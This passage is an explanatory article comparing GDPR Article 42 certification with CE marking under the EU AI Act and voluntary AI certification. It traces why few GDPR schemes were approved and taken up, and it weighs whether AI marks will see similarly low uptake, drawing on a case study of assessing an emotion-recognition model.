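# GDPR Article 42 certification and what its low uptake suggests about AI certification

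## How GDPR certification and AI Act marks work

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, companies can volunteer for an outside check of how they handle personal data and receive a certificate if they pass. Few certification schemes won approval in the years that followed. The EU's AI Act introduces its own mark for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and companies can also buy private AI certificates. Does the record of GDPR certification give reason to doubt that companies will use the AI marks?

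How an AI mark works depends largely on which mark is meant, and people who work with these rules do confuse them. The CNPD, the data protection authority that enforces the GDPR in Luxembourg, scheduled a session for October 2026 on how GDPR certification and the AI Act's mark fit together, because so many practitioners kept encountering the question. The easiest way to distinguish the two is to follow one applicant through each process.

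### A cloud company seeks a GDPR certificate

A mid-sized company might host payroll records for other firms. Under the GDPR, those firms are controllers, because they decide why and how to use the data, and the company is a processor, because it handles the data on their behalf. The company might want to show new customers that it does this properly.

Certification requires a scheme, meaning the criteria and procedures for the assessment. The body that writes and maintains the criteria is the scheme owner, which has a lot of freedom over scope. According to *GDPR certification* (2026), a factsheet from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, a scheme can be national or European and can cover processing in general or one field, such as human resources or cloud computing. It can serve controllers, processors or both.

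The scheme owner then needs a regulator to approve the criteria. Under Article 42 of the GDPR, a national data protection authority can approve criteria for use in its own country after the EDPB has given an opinion on them. Alternatively, the EDPB can approve the criteria itself, which may result in a European Data Protection Seal, valid across the European Economic Area. The EDPB keeps a public register of approved schemes.

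Approval at this point covers only the criteria. No company holds a certificate yet, and none will unless a certification body takes up the scheme and a customer wants it. The number of approved schemes is therefore a poor guide to the number of certificates, since one scheme can lead to thousands or none.

A certification body then assesses the payroll host. This body needs accreditation, which is official recognition that it is competent to certify. Article 43 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets each member state decide whether the data protection authority, the national accreditation body, or both grant accreditation. In Luxembourg, the data protection authority, the CNPD, grants it. In Poland, the data protection authority, UODO, explains that the Polish Centre for Accreditation grants it, using ISO/IEC 17065 (the international standard for bodies that certify products,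 processes and services) and UODO's additional requirements.

To be accredited, a certification body must show expertise and independence, commit to the approved criteria, and have procedures for issuing, reviewing and withdrawing certificates. It must also run a complaints process that is transparent to the public and show that it has no conflict of interests. Accreditation lasts at most five years and is renewable. Whoever granted it must revoke it if the body no longer meets the conditions.

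The payroll host can now apply. It first has to decide what to submit, because the certificate will cover only that. The CNIL's *What can be certified?* (2025), a guide from the French data protection authority, gives the example of a bank that submits its entire online account service, so the assessor examines everything from sign-up to the data exchanges behind the app. An online retailer in the same guide submits only its login process. Both could be certified, but the retailer would have to make clear in its advertising that its certificate covers only the login process.

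The company must open its processing to the certification body and hand over whatever information the assessment needs. The assessor looks at documents and at actual practice, then records in an evaluation report whether the applicant meets each criterion. If the answer is yes, the certification body informs the data protection authority before it issues the certificate, which gives the authority a chance to stop it. It must also give the authority its reasons. (Article 42 allows a data protection authority to issue certificates itself, too.)

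The certificate lasts at most three years. During that time the certification body monitors the company and must withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the requirements. The company pays for the initial assessment, the certificate and the audits. The certification body sets the prices according to the company's size, the complexity of its processing and the scope it chose.

Certification is voluntary, yet a scheme owner, a regulator and an accreditor must all finish their work before the first customer can apply.

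### What the certificate gives and withholds

The payroll host pays mostly for evidence. Under Article 24 of the GDPR, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, a controller may use certification as "an element by which to demonstrate compliance". The certificate is not proof of compliance, and a regulator will weigh it along with everything else in the file.

Certification has a more commercial use for processors. Article 28 requires controllers to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the CNIL notes that a certificate helps a processor show that it offers them. For a company that hosts other firms' payrolls, this may well be the best reason to apply.

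Certification can also affect fines. Under Article 83, an authority deciding whether to fine a company, and how much, must consider several factors, including adherence to an approved certification mechanism. The article does not promise a lower fine for certified companies. The CNIL interprets certification as a possible mitigating or aggravating circumstance. Its guide gives no example of an aggravating case, but one might be a company that passed an assessment, advertised the fact and then dropped the safeguards it had shown to the assessor.

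The last benefit is that a certificate can help justify sending personal data outside Europe. The GDPR restricts such transfers, and Article 46 lists certification among the safeguards that can justify them, provided the recipient also makes binding and enforceable commitments to apply the protections. The recipient must hold the certificate. If the payroll host wants to send records to a support contractor in India, for example, the contractor would have to obtain one, even if the host is already certified.

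Under Article 42(4), however, a certificate "does not reduce the responsibility" of its holder for complying with the GDPR, and it does not limit the regulator's powers. The CNIL says that a certified organisation may still face sanctions. One reason is that the assessment covered only what the applicant put forward. The other is that the criteria do not cover every GDPR obligation, partly so that small firms can afford a narrow assessment.

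The EDPB describes certification more favourably in its factsheet, telling companies that it helps to show they took all the appropriate steps after a complaint or a data breach. The claim is fair but limited, and the factsheet is promotional. Article 42 also obliges the EDPB to encourage certification. Under the GDPR, certification creates no legal presumption in the holder's favour, whereas the AI Act offers such a presumption to companies that follow its standards.

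### A hiring tool gets its CE marking

A second imagined company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk in one of two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses under eight headings, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and the hiring tool falls under the employment heading. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, covered by one of those laws.

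The provider of a high-risk AI system (the AI Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) starts from the Act's requirements. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) lists those in Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company designs, tests and monitors what it sells.

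These are broad duties. How accurate is accurate enough? Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request, and once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that the system meets the requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The provider may also ignore the standard and prove its case some other way. (The standards are running late, which is one reason why the high-risk rules will only apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.)

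The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the system meets the requirements. The hiring tool's provider does this itself, with no outside assessor. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. Under Annex VI of the Act, reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*, it "declares on its sole responsibility" that the system complies. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it available for the authorities, and gives the product the same CE marking used on toys and phone chargers.

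*Article 43* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out which AI systems their providers may assess and which an outside body must assess.

- **Annex III, points 2 to 8.** The provider assesses itself. This is seven of the eight headings, and the Act gives no role to an outside body.
- **Annex III, point 1 (biometrics).** A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place, may choose between assessing itself and going to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated for this work. If there are no such standards or specifications, or the provider has not applied them in full, it must go to the notified body. Where a standard carries an official restriction, the outside assessment is compulsory for the restricted part.
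- **AI in products under Section A of Annex I.** The procedure in the product's own safety law applies, and the AI requirements become part of it.

Under the biometrics rule, standards help a provider prove compliance and also let it avoid an outside assessment. Once the rules apply, every new biometric system must go to a notified body for as long as the standards and specifications are missing. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority (the regulator that oversees products already on sale) replaces the notified body.

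In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the paragraph of Article 43 that covers products. It settled a concern among manufacturers by confirming that a product does not need an outside assessment merely because it contains high-risk AI. If a product's safety law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess it without an outside assessor, they can still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. If a system falls under both annexes, the product law's procedure applies.

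Outside assessment under the AI Act looks similar to GDPR certification. Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, describe it as an audit of the quality management system and an inspection of the technical documentation. They also report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065 as the standard for AI Act notified bodies. GDPR certification bodies work under the same standard, so the two systems may draw on much the same pool of auditors.

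A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning after its release does not need one for changes that the provider fixed and documented beforehand. The Commission can move the other seven Annex III headings, wholly or partly, from self-assessment to outside assessment. Before doing so, it has to consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

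Unlike the payroll host, the maker of the hiring tool has no choice about the mark, because once the rules apply it is unlawful to sell a new high-risk system in the EU without the assessment and the marking. Yet the mark rests on the maker's own declaration, so in one respect a buyer learns less from it than from a GDPR certificate, which involves a check by an independent assessor. Kuch and Kirmes would not call the mark certification, because under the international standards only an accredited third party can certify.

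### Voluntary AI certification

A company can also buy an AI certificate that no law requires. The best-known kind shows that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and controls for developing or using AI. The applicant hires a certification body accredited for this kind of audit. Kuch and Kirmes consider the certificate useful evidence in tenders and dealings between businesses.

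The certificate covers the organisation rather than any particular AI system, so, as Autischer and colleagues stress, it does not by itself mean compliance with the AI Act. Kuch and Kirmes nonetheless call certificates of this type the only "trust anchor" available for complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, since there are still no agreed measures for such things as bias in a dataset or the robustness of a model. Both work for Germany's national accreditation body, which accredits certifiers, so their view should be discounted somewhat. But the lack of agreed measures is real, and it would also be a problem for any assessor who tried to test the system directly.

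Autischer and colleagues show what a company can achieve by voluntarily assessing its own AI system. They took a facial emotion-recognition model from an art installation, a film whose plot changes with the viewer's expression, and rebuilt it so that they could alter it. They then assessed it against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. At first, the data had too little information about race and age to test whether the model was fair. With better data and further fixes, the new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of its six dimensions they examined. This brought the system no closer to a CE marking in law, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and emotion recognition comes under the biometrics heading, where a provider that cannot rely on harmonised standards must go to a notified body.

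| | GDPR certification | CE marking under the AI Act | Voluntary AI certification (ISO/IEC 42001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must use it** | Nobody, under Article 42 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nobody |
| **Who assesses** | An accredited certification body, or the data protection authority | The provider for most Annex III uses; the provider or a notified body for biometrics; for regulated products, whoever the product law names | An accredited certification body |
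| **Who approves the criteria** | A national data protection authority or the EDPB | EU lawmakers set the requirements; the Commission cites the harmonised standards | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC; no regulator |
| **Legal effect** | Evidence of compliance, a factor in fines and a possible basis for transfers abroad; no presumption of conformity | Condition for selling in the EU; presumption of conformity for providers that follow cited standards | None under the AI Act |

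## How few GDPR schemes were approved, and why uptake stayed low

The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, but for almost four years no company could obtain an Article 42 certificate because no data protection authority had approved criteria for certifying data processing. Companies may have had little interest in certification, but that did not affect uptake in those years.

Low uptake of GDPR certification may mean that few schemes won approval, or that few companies applied to the schemes that existed. The schemes are fairly easy to trace, but there is surprisingly little public information about certificates.

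### Schemes approved from 2018 to 2026

Luxembourg had the first approved scheme. Its regulator, the CNPD, wrote the criteria and therefore owns the scheme. According to the CNPD's *The certification scheme "GDPR CARPA"*, the regulator consulted on a draft in June 2018 and again in May 2021, sent the criteria to the EDPB at the end of 2021, adopted them on 13 May 2022, and on 12 October 2022 accredited EY PFS Solutions to issue certificates. This was the first accreditation of a GDPR certification body in Europe, as Delev reported in *Luxembourg delivers first GDPR accreditation* (2022).

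Two days earlier, on 10 October 2022, the EDPB had approved Europrivacy as the first European Data Protection Seal, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. The scheme's owner, the European Centre for Certification and Privacy, is also based in Luxembourg. The first version was open to controllers and processors in the European Economic Area (EEA) and covered any processing except that of genetic data.

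Two other owners have since obtained European seals. The EDPB approved the seal of Brand Compliance, a Dutch company, in December 2024, building on a September 2023 opinion (Digital Policy Alert, *European Data Protection Seal*). The other owner, EuroPriSe, began in 2007, long before the GDPR, as a voluntary seal for IT products and services (Medzini, 2021, *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*). Three data protection authorities belonged to the founding consortium, and one of them ran the seal until 2013. EuroPriSe still had to seek approval under the GDPR for its national criteria and its European seal.

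Approvals have become more frequent. The EDPB's *Certification* page lists eight opinions between December 2024 and April 2026 on the certification criteria of schemes from Germany, the Netherlands, France, Austria, Greece and Luxembourg.

The EDPB adopted its latest two opinions on 16 April 2026, both about Europrivacy. Opinion 14/2026 approved an updated version that also covers companies outside the EEA that are already subject to the GDPR because they sell to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. Opinion 15/2026 approved criteria for data importers, organisations abroad that receive personal data from Europe. An importer's certificate can now help to justify the transfer. According to the CNPD's *International data transfers* (2026), these are the first approved certification instruments for organisations outside the EEA. The GDPR had offered certification as a basis for transfers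 since 2018, but for almost eight years there was no approved scheme that organisations could use for this purpose.

### Counting schemes and certificates

In August 2026 the EDPB's public register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, listed 17 items, but not all of them were separate schemes. At least 14 were sets of certification criteria, written by only ten owners. At least two others were requirements for accrediting certification bodies, one from Greece and one from Germany.

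| Scheme owner | Authority | What the criteria cover | Register entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre for Certification and Privacy (Europrivacy) | Luxembourg | Processing in general; data importers abroad | 3 European |
| Brand Compliance | Netherlands | Processing in general | 1 national, 1 European |
| EuroPriSe Cert | North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany | Processing by processors | 1 national, 1 European |
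| CNPD (GDPR-CARPA) | Luxembourg | Processing in general, with exclusions | 1 national |
| TÜV NORD CERT | North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany | Processing in general | 1 national |
| Competence Centre Trusted Cloud (AUDITOR) | North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany | Cloud services | 1 national |
| Datenschutz cert | Bremen, Germany | IT-supported processing | 1 national |
| BDO Austria | Austria | Processing in general | 1 national |
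| DSGVO-zt | Austria | Processing in general, controllers only | 1 national |
| Lexing | France | Processing in general, controllers only | 1 national |

Europrivacy has three entries because the register still lists the 2022 version alongside the two sets from April 2026. Half of the 14 sets of criteria received their EDPB opinion in December 2024 or later.

Other counts differ. The French authority's map of January 2026, the CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), leaves out EuroPriSe but has a Greek scheme for human resources, which would make eleven owners. It also includes French certificates for data protection officers and for training providers. These are not certificates for data processing, which IAPP's *Four GDPR certification myths dispelled* gives as the only thing that Article 42 certification covers. (The IAPP is a professional association for privacy specialists.)

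There appears to be no published total of companies certified under these schemes in the EU. The EDPB's register lists only the schemes. Luxembourg is home to both GDPR-CARPA and Europrivacy, and the CNPD's *Rapport annuel 2025* counts 846 complaints, 425 data breaches and 36 training sessions, but its chapter on certification gives no number of certificates.

Europrivacy's owner must know the total number of certificates, because a certificate only becomes valid once it appears in the scheme's official registry. The public can search the registry for a particular certificate, but the site does not show a total. Europrivacy's message to supporters, *Happy New Year 2026* (2026), reported that certification bodies had delivered "many more" certificates in 2025 but gave no number.

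Some individual certifications have been reported. Aindo's *What is Europrivacy and why does it matter?* describes one from July 2024, when the certification body DNV certified the company's processing for generating synthetic health data. The total is probably small, since a scheme owner with thousands of certificates would have good reason to advertise them, but this is a guess based on the absence of such advertising. The evidence that few companies hold certificates comes mainly from what businesses have told the European Commission.

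### Why so few schemes reached companies

In the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), businesses blame the approval process for the low uptake of certification, saying that developing it is "slow and complex". In response, the Commission asked data protection authorities for clearer timelines.

This testimony comes from people who would benefit from easier approval, but the dates support it. GDPR-CARPA took almost four years from first consultation to adoption, even though its owner was a regulator. Part of the delay came from going first, since the CNPD was also helping the EDPB set up the procedures for adopting criteria. That does not explain the delays to later schemes. The CNPD was reviewing Europrivacy's criteria for data importers throughout 2024 and 2025, in what it calls the informal phase. It filed the formal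 application in late January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool* (2026), and the EDPB approved the criteria about eleven weeks later. A deadline for the formal stage alone would therefore have saved very little time.

Data protection authorities may have had too few staff. The Commission reports that only five consider their staffing adequate. In 2025, seven years after the GDPR began to apply, a group of authorities including the CNPD was also still developing a common method for reviewing schemes.

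The Commission's report also describes codes of conduct, a related GDPR tool in which an industry association writes data protection rules for its members. By 2024 authorities had approved only two EU-wide codes and six national ones, and businesses complained of burdensome requirements, long approvals and regulators who did not engage. Codes and certificates have similar procedures and both stalled, which suggests that the procedures may be part of the problem. But both also bring much the same modest legal benefits, so the comparison cannot show whether the procedures or the limited benefits kept uptake low.

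The procedure's many layers came out of the negotiations over the GDPR, which Medzini reconstructed from 466 documents obtained through freedom of information requests and leaks of Council papers. The Commission had proposed to give itself broad powers to fill in the details of the GDPR, and member states in the Council objected. Building on a German proposal, the Council brought in accredited private bodies, first to monitor codes of conduct and then to certify. The European Parliament preferred to have authorities issue the certificates themselves, after accredited auditors had done the assessment. The Council's version won, with the European Data Protection Seal added.

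Medzini warns that each extra layer adds complexity, but his concern is that more intermediaries give industry more bodies to capture and create more bodies that could fail to hold companies to account. He published in 2021, before any authority had approved a scheme, and did not measure uptake. His study is good evidence of how the layers came about, but it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that they kept schemes off the market.

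In Luxembourg, a certification body needs separate accreditation for each scheme it wants to use. The CNPD first judges whether the applicant is ready, then carries out a full audit. It tries to finish within six months, and ends the procedure if major problems would take more than four months to fix. EY PFS Solutions was accredited for GDPR-CARPA in 2022 but for Europrivacy only in October 2025. Nobody has published the reason for the gap. The firm may have applied late because it saw few customers, in which case weak demand limited supply.

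Limiting schemes to one country also contributed to low uptake. In 2017, before the GDPR applied, the think tank CIPL asked for a common EU baseline in *Certifications, Seals and Marks under the GDPR*. Instead, most scheme owners started with one country. GDPR-CARPA is open only to organisations established in Luxembourg, and Brand Compliance's first criteria only to those in the Netherlands. A company in Spain cannot use any of the national schemes in the table. It could apply to Europrivacy after October 2022, however, so fragmentation explains low uptake better in the early years than in the later ones.

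Europe had plenty of privacy certification schemes, but few with Article 42 approval. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms* (2019), a study for the Commission, identified 117 schemes and examined 15 of them closely. Seven years later, the EDPB's register lists about ten scheme owners. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the study counted schemes without Article 42 approval, and some of their owners may never have wanted it. It is not known how many owners tried for approval and gave up.

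### General or specific criteria

Regulators also had to decide how detailed a scheme's criteria should be. A scheme for a specific kind of processing can set out exactly what a company must do, which is harder when the criteria have to fit everything from payroll to medical research.

Von Grafenstein, a data protection researcher, objected to general schemes in a position statement addressed to the EDPB, calling them "black boxes". If the criteria are abstract, an authority that approves them cannot know how a certification body will apply the GDPR to a given case. The EDPB then has nothing concrete to examine in its procedure for keeping national authorities consistent, and the public learns little from reading the criteria.

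The EDPB did not accept that general schemes should be ruled out. Its factsheet treats general and specific schemes as equally valid, and most of the owners in the table have general ones. A practical reason to allow general schemes is that every scheme needs its own approval, so a market of specific schemes would have sent far more applications through an already slow process.

*Certification as guidance for data protection by design* (2023) looked at officially approved schemes and found that their requirements can contain concrete use cases, which help a controller understand what the law expects. So von Grafenstein's complaint is also too sweeping if it means that approved criteria are always vague. But Medzini notes that the GDPR itself gives little information about the criteria for approving a scheme, which probably made scheme owners' work harder. No one has documented whether vague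 criteria put companies off applying. Some companies might even prefer vague criteria, which leave more room to argue that existing practice is good enough.

### Why companies may not have applied

There is less evidence on demand. The 2019 study lists economic considerations, quality, endorsement by authorities, and trust or reputation as factors that affect the uptake of standards and certificates. These are plausible, but the study came out before any company could buy an Article 42 certificate, so it could not include data on companies that declined one.

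Cost is the most obvious possible explanation for the low uptake. The EDPB's factsheet gives no cost figures, but GDPR-CARPA requires a full audit every year. The company also takes on obligations under its agreement with the certification body, which the IAPP notes are separate from its GDPR duties. Meeting these requirements is probably expensive. But without prices or a survey of companies that considered certification and declined, the effect of cost on uptake is an inference.

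The legal reward is small, as figures on fines partly show. Authorities consider a certificate when deciding on fines, so its value depends on how likely and how large a fine is. By the Commission's 2024 count, authorities had imposed over 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion, with two thirds of that amount coming from Ireland. An ordinary company faces much lower stakes. In 2025, Luxembourg's CNPD imposed seven fines in national cases, totaling €216,061, or about €31,000 each. A Luxembourg firm that bought a certificate mainly to reduce a fine would be protecting itself against a small and unlikely loss. The calculation is different for a large technology company, which risks much larger fines but can also afford its own lawyers.

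The clearest commercial benefit of certification was being able to use it to transfer personal data outside the EEA, but companies could not do this until April 2026. The CNPD writes that organisations outside the EEA were particularly waiting for it. There is indirect evidence that they would have accepted a long procedure. In 2025 the CNPD was the lead authority on seven applications for binding corporate rules, which let a multinational group send personal data between its own companies once a regulator has approved them. It approved those of Ferrero and Northern Trust that October. Some of the low uptake was therefore probably due to transfer certification being unavailable, rather than to weak demand.

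(Campaigners had feared the opposite problem. EDRi's *Are GDPR certification schemes the next data transfer disaster?* (2018) warned about national schemes with only an indirect link to the data protection authority. In the event there was no scheme for transfers to go wrong.)

Many companies also already have a certificate, usually to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It has no status under Article 42, but customers recognise it. A GDPR certificate does not necessarily replace it. The CNPD says that GDPR-CARPA does not certify the security of processing and that a company wanting assurance on security should consider other certificates. For such a company, GDPR certification means a second audit. The 2019 study found that businesses seemed to favour European and international standards over national ones, which also counts against a certificate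 available in only one country. Competition from ISO is therefore a likely cause of low uptake, but there is no count of companies that chose an ISO certificate instead.

The reasons schemes were held back are thus much better documented than the reasons companies didn't apply for certification, partly because approvals leave dated records and decisions not to apply don't.

### Lachaud's prediction

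Lachaud predicted that GDPR certification would fail in *Why the certification process defined in the General Data Protection Regulation cannot be successful* (2016), two years before the GDPR applied. His later thesis, *What could be the contribution of certification to data protection*, argues that "certain debatable choices" in the GDPR undermine what certification could contribute. *What the GDPR tells about certification* adds that certification is a free market, which is difficult or perhaps impossible to monitor entirely. He therefore doubts the lawmakers' attempt to supervise how schemes are designed and run.

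Lawmakers required regulators to approve every scheme, and for almost four years at the start, regulators approved none. Private certification continued outside the GDPR system. Europrivacy's owner now also has Interprivacy, a worldwide seal that the International Accreditation Forum approved in 2025.

"Cannot" was too strong, though. Authorities have approved schemes, three owners have European seals, and at least some companies have certificates. The recent run of approvals is consistent with a system that started very late, whereas Lachaud's argument gives no reason to expect it. But if the new schemes find no customers, the approvals could also be consistent with a failing system. The scheme owners could settle the matter by publishing how many certificates they have issued.

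## The case that AI certification will also see low uptake

Regulators took almost four years to approve the first GDPR certification scheme. AI certification might follow the same pattern, with few companies seeking voluntary marks and the AI Act's CE marking arriving late. Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in print, and most sceptics of AI certification have other reasons for their doubts.

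### Who doubts AI certification, and why

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, come closest. They wanted better ways to control machine-learning systems, which learn from data and help decide such things as loans and bail, and they saw Article 42 as a way to certify them. An assessor could certify the algorithm, by checking how its makers designed it or how well its outputs perform, or certify the organisation that uses it to make decisions. Each sector could have its own standards.

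Edwards and Veale found this exciting, but they called the history of privacy seals "dispiriting", partly because there was little proof that users treat seals as a sign of trust. Organisations might therefore not pay for a seal unless it spared them stricter regulation.

They wrote before the GDPR applied, so their evidence came from older private seals. No later author appears to have cited the record of Article 42 as a reason to doubt AI marks. Lachaud would be the most likely to do so, having predicted in 2016 that GDPR certification could not succeed. But *Regulating AI. A label to complete the proposed Act on Artificial Intelligence* (Stuurman and Lachaud, 2022) explored a voluntary label for AI, which suggests that Lachaud did not consider voluntary marks hopeless.

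Other authors doubt parts of the AI Act for reasons that have little to do with the GDPR. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave raised a doubt about incentives in the title of a talk on the Act's voluntary codes, where he asked whether they were "a case of no sticks, no carrots?" The talk was announced in the University of Oslo's *Regulation of "low-risk" AI systems under the forthcoming AI Act* (2024). Casarosa (2022), in *Cybersecurity certification of Artificial Intelligence*, cites Lachaud's work on GDPR certification in a footnote, but objects that the draft AI Act overlapped with the EU's separate cybersecurity certification system and that lawmakers had not coordinated the two. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

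The sceptics' strongest case therefore has to be built from the GDPR record.

### The argument from the GDPR record

It runs roughly as follows:

1. A voluntary mark with little legal reward attracts few applicants.
2. If officials must approve a scheme in several stages before anyone can use it, the scheme arrives late.
3. Broad legal duties are hard to turn into criteria that an auditor can check.
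4. AI certification has all these features.

The GDPR record best supports the claim about approval, because the dates are public. The stages also come in a fixed order, as Medzini notes, so a delay at one stage delays all the later ones.

The claim about criteria also has decent support. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, a 2019 study for the Commission, found that the GDPR is explicit that companies can certify their processing operations, but unclear about what the certificate should attest. It could cover data security alone or every duty in the GDPR. Von Grafenstein argues that if the criteria stay general, the authority has to settle the legal questions afterwards, one certificate at a time, which adds to the workload of already overloaded offices. He was arguing for specific schemes and describing a risk he had not measured. Some approved schemes do contain concrete use cases,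 so the difficulty can be overcome.

The claim about reward matters most. Even if regulators approved schemes within weeks and every criterion were clear, companies would not pay for a certificate that did nothing for them. A large enough reward, however, can persuade companies to go through a slow procedure, as seems to happen with binding corporate rules. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) write in *AI Certification: Advancing Ethical Practice by Reducing Information Asymmetries* that customer demand is usually the main reason companies join voluntary programmes. If they are right, uptake of a mark without legal benefits will depend almost entirely on whether customers ask for it.

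The GDPR record is good evidence that approval is slow, but it gives sceptics little evidence that companies are indifferent to certification, because no certificates were on offer before 2022 and there has been no public total since.

### Voluntary marks for AI

The AI Act has its own voluntary arrangement for systems that are not high-risk. Article 95, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 95 Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, requires member states and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees the Act) to encourage codes of conduct. A company that joins a code agrees to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to a system that is exempt from them. For example, the maker of a film-recommendation tool could accept the same record-keeping and human-oversight rules as the maker of the hiring tool.

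Lawmakers set out their hopes for these codes in the Act's preamble. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165* states that following the requirements voluntarily "may lead to a larger uptake of ethical and trustworthy AI". It also suggests drawing on existing industry practices such as model cards, which are short documents describing what a model does and how its makers tested it.

Companies or their trade associations can write codes of conduct under Article 95 of the AI Act. A code may include some way of checking its members, but no law requires an outside assessor, so these codes are closer to GDPR codes of conduct than to GDPR certification. Authorities had approved only eight GDPR codes by 2024. Article 95 codes do not need a regulator's approval, however, so if few companies join them, slow approval cannot be the reason.

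The sceptics' argument that companies gain too little from joining is stronger for AI codes of conduct than it was for GDPR certification. A GDPR certificate can at least affect fines and data transfers. Article 95 of the AI Act attaches no legal benefit to joining a code, while a company that joins takes on duties that its competitors don't have. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) observed in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission's first draft only encouraged codes for systems that aren't high-risk, and lawmakers kept that approach after three years of negotiation.

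Stuurman and Lachaud wanted something closer to a certificate. They argued that the draft Act's focus on high-risk systems left many others "with potentially serious impact on fundamental rights" almost free of AI-specific rules, and they discussed a voluntary labelling scheme for medium- and low-risk systems. Their abstract justifies the label by this gap and does not mention GDPR certification, so it gives no basis for treating the label as a lesson from Article 42. Lachaud had attacked the GDPR's certification process in a 2016 paper, but he could consistently support a voluntary label that used a different process.

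Lawmakers did not adopt the label. If they had, it would have had the same problem of offering companies little reward, because they can sell low-risk systems without having to prove anything or obtain a certificate. Buyers would have had to ask for the label, or at least prefer products that carried it.

Private certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is already on the market, and the sceptics' argument applies to it only in part. The standard exists, auditors can work with it, and no data protection authority has to approve it, so only the lack of legal reward still applies. The same is true of AIA Cert, a newer product from ECCP, the owner of Europrivacy. ECCP's *Standards & Certification* advertises it as a scheme "for certifying compliance with the European AI Act", the OECD's AI principles and the Council of Europe's AI convention. AIA Cert gives no presumption of conformity, so a company with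 a high-risk system could pay for a private certificate of compliance with the Act and still have to do the full conformity assessment.

### Two attempts to assess a real AI system

A team in Graz has tried twice to find out in practice whether assessors can turn the AI Act's broad duties into checkable criteria. Both trials used the Fraunhofer catalogue, essentially a long, structured questionnaire, and the emotion-recognition model from the interactive film installation.

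In the first trial, described in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) assessed the system as they found it. They described its functions and boundaries, traced its life cycle, and rated its risk in six areas. Four were medium risk: fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control. They examined only fairness and reliability in detail.

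The system failed, but its reliability was judged certifiable once its testing and documentation improved. Its fairness was further from being certifiable because the developers had not defined which groups to compare or how to measure bias.

The team could not assess some things at all. The installation's makers had not disclosed which trained model they used, so the team had to assume it was the standard one. The lead developer answered questions, but the developers had moved on years earlier and nobody was left to fill the gaps or fix the faults. The catalogue also took a long time to complete, had near-duplicate questions and gave little guidance on how to answer them. Because it relies on documents, the team thought it almost unusable for a project that consists only of code. A more technical catalogue from the certification company TÜV Austria might have helped, but the company has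 not published all of it.

The second trial, in 2026, used the version that Autischer and colleagues had rebuilt. It picked the right one of four emotions about 54% of the time, which looks tolerable on paper. But its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when a model with no idea at all would score 25%. An assessor who read only the accuracy figures would have missed this. (The rebuilt model may not be a faithful copy. The team reports about 1,700 adjustable parameters for it and over 15,000 for the original, so the original may not have had the same flaw.)

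The team then improved the model and its data.

| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 54% | 68% |
| **Average confidence** | 27% | 79% |
| **Accuracy by race** | Not reported | Nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces, 62% for African-American faces |
| **Accuracy for people aged 70 and over** | Not reported | 46% |

The improved model met the 60% minimum for accuracy, and the team considered the gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups acceptable. They also accepted the poor result for older people, because they could find no more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They said somebody would have to fix that result before the model was used for other purposes.

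These are reasonable decisions for an art installation. But the team had no harmonised standard for how large a gap is acceptable, and a stricter assessor could have failed the system on the same numbers. That supports the sceptics' argument about criteria, because the questionnaire listed what to examine but the team had to decide what was good enough. The trials provide no evidence about uptake. They cover one small system, the people who built the improved model also assessed it, and no company had to decide whether the exercise was worth paying for. The catalogue did at least lead to a better model.

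### Late standards and the CE marking

The CE marking is mandatory, so the argument about weak rewards does not apply to it. But some of what companies need may not be ready in time.

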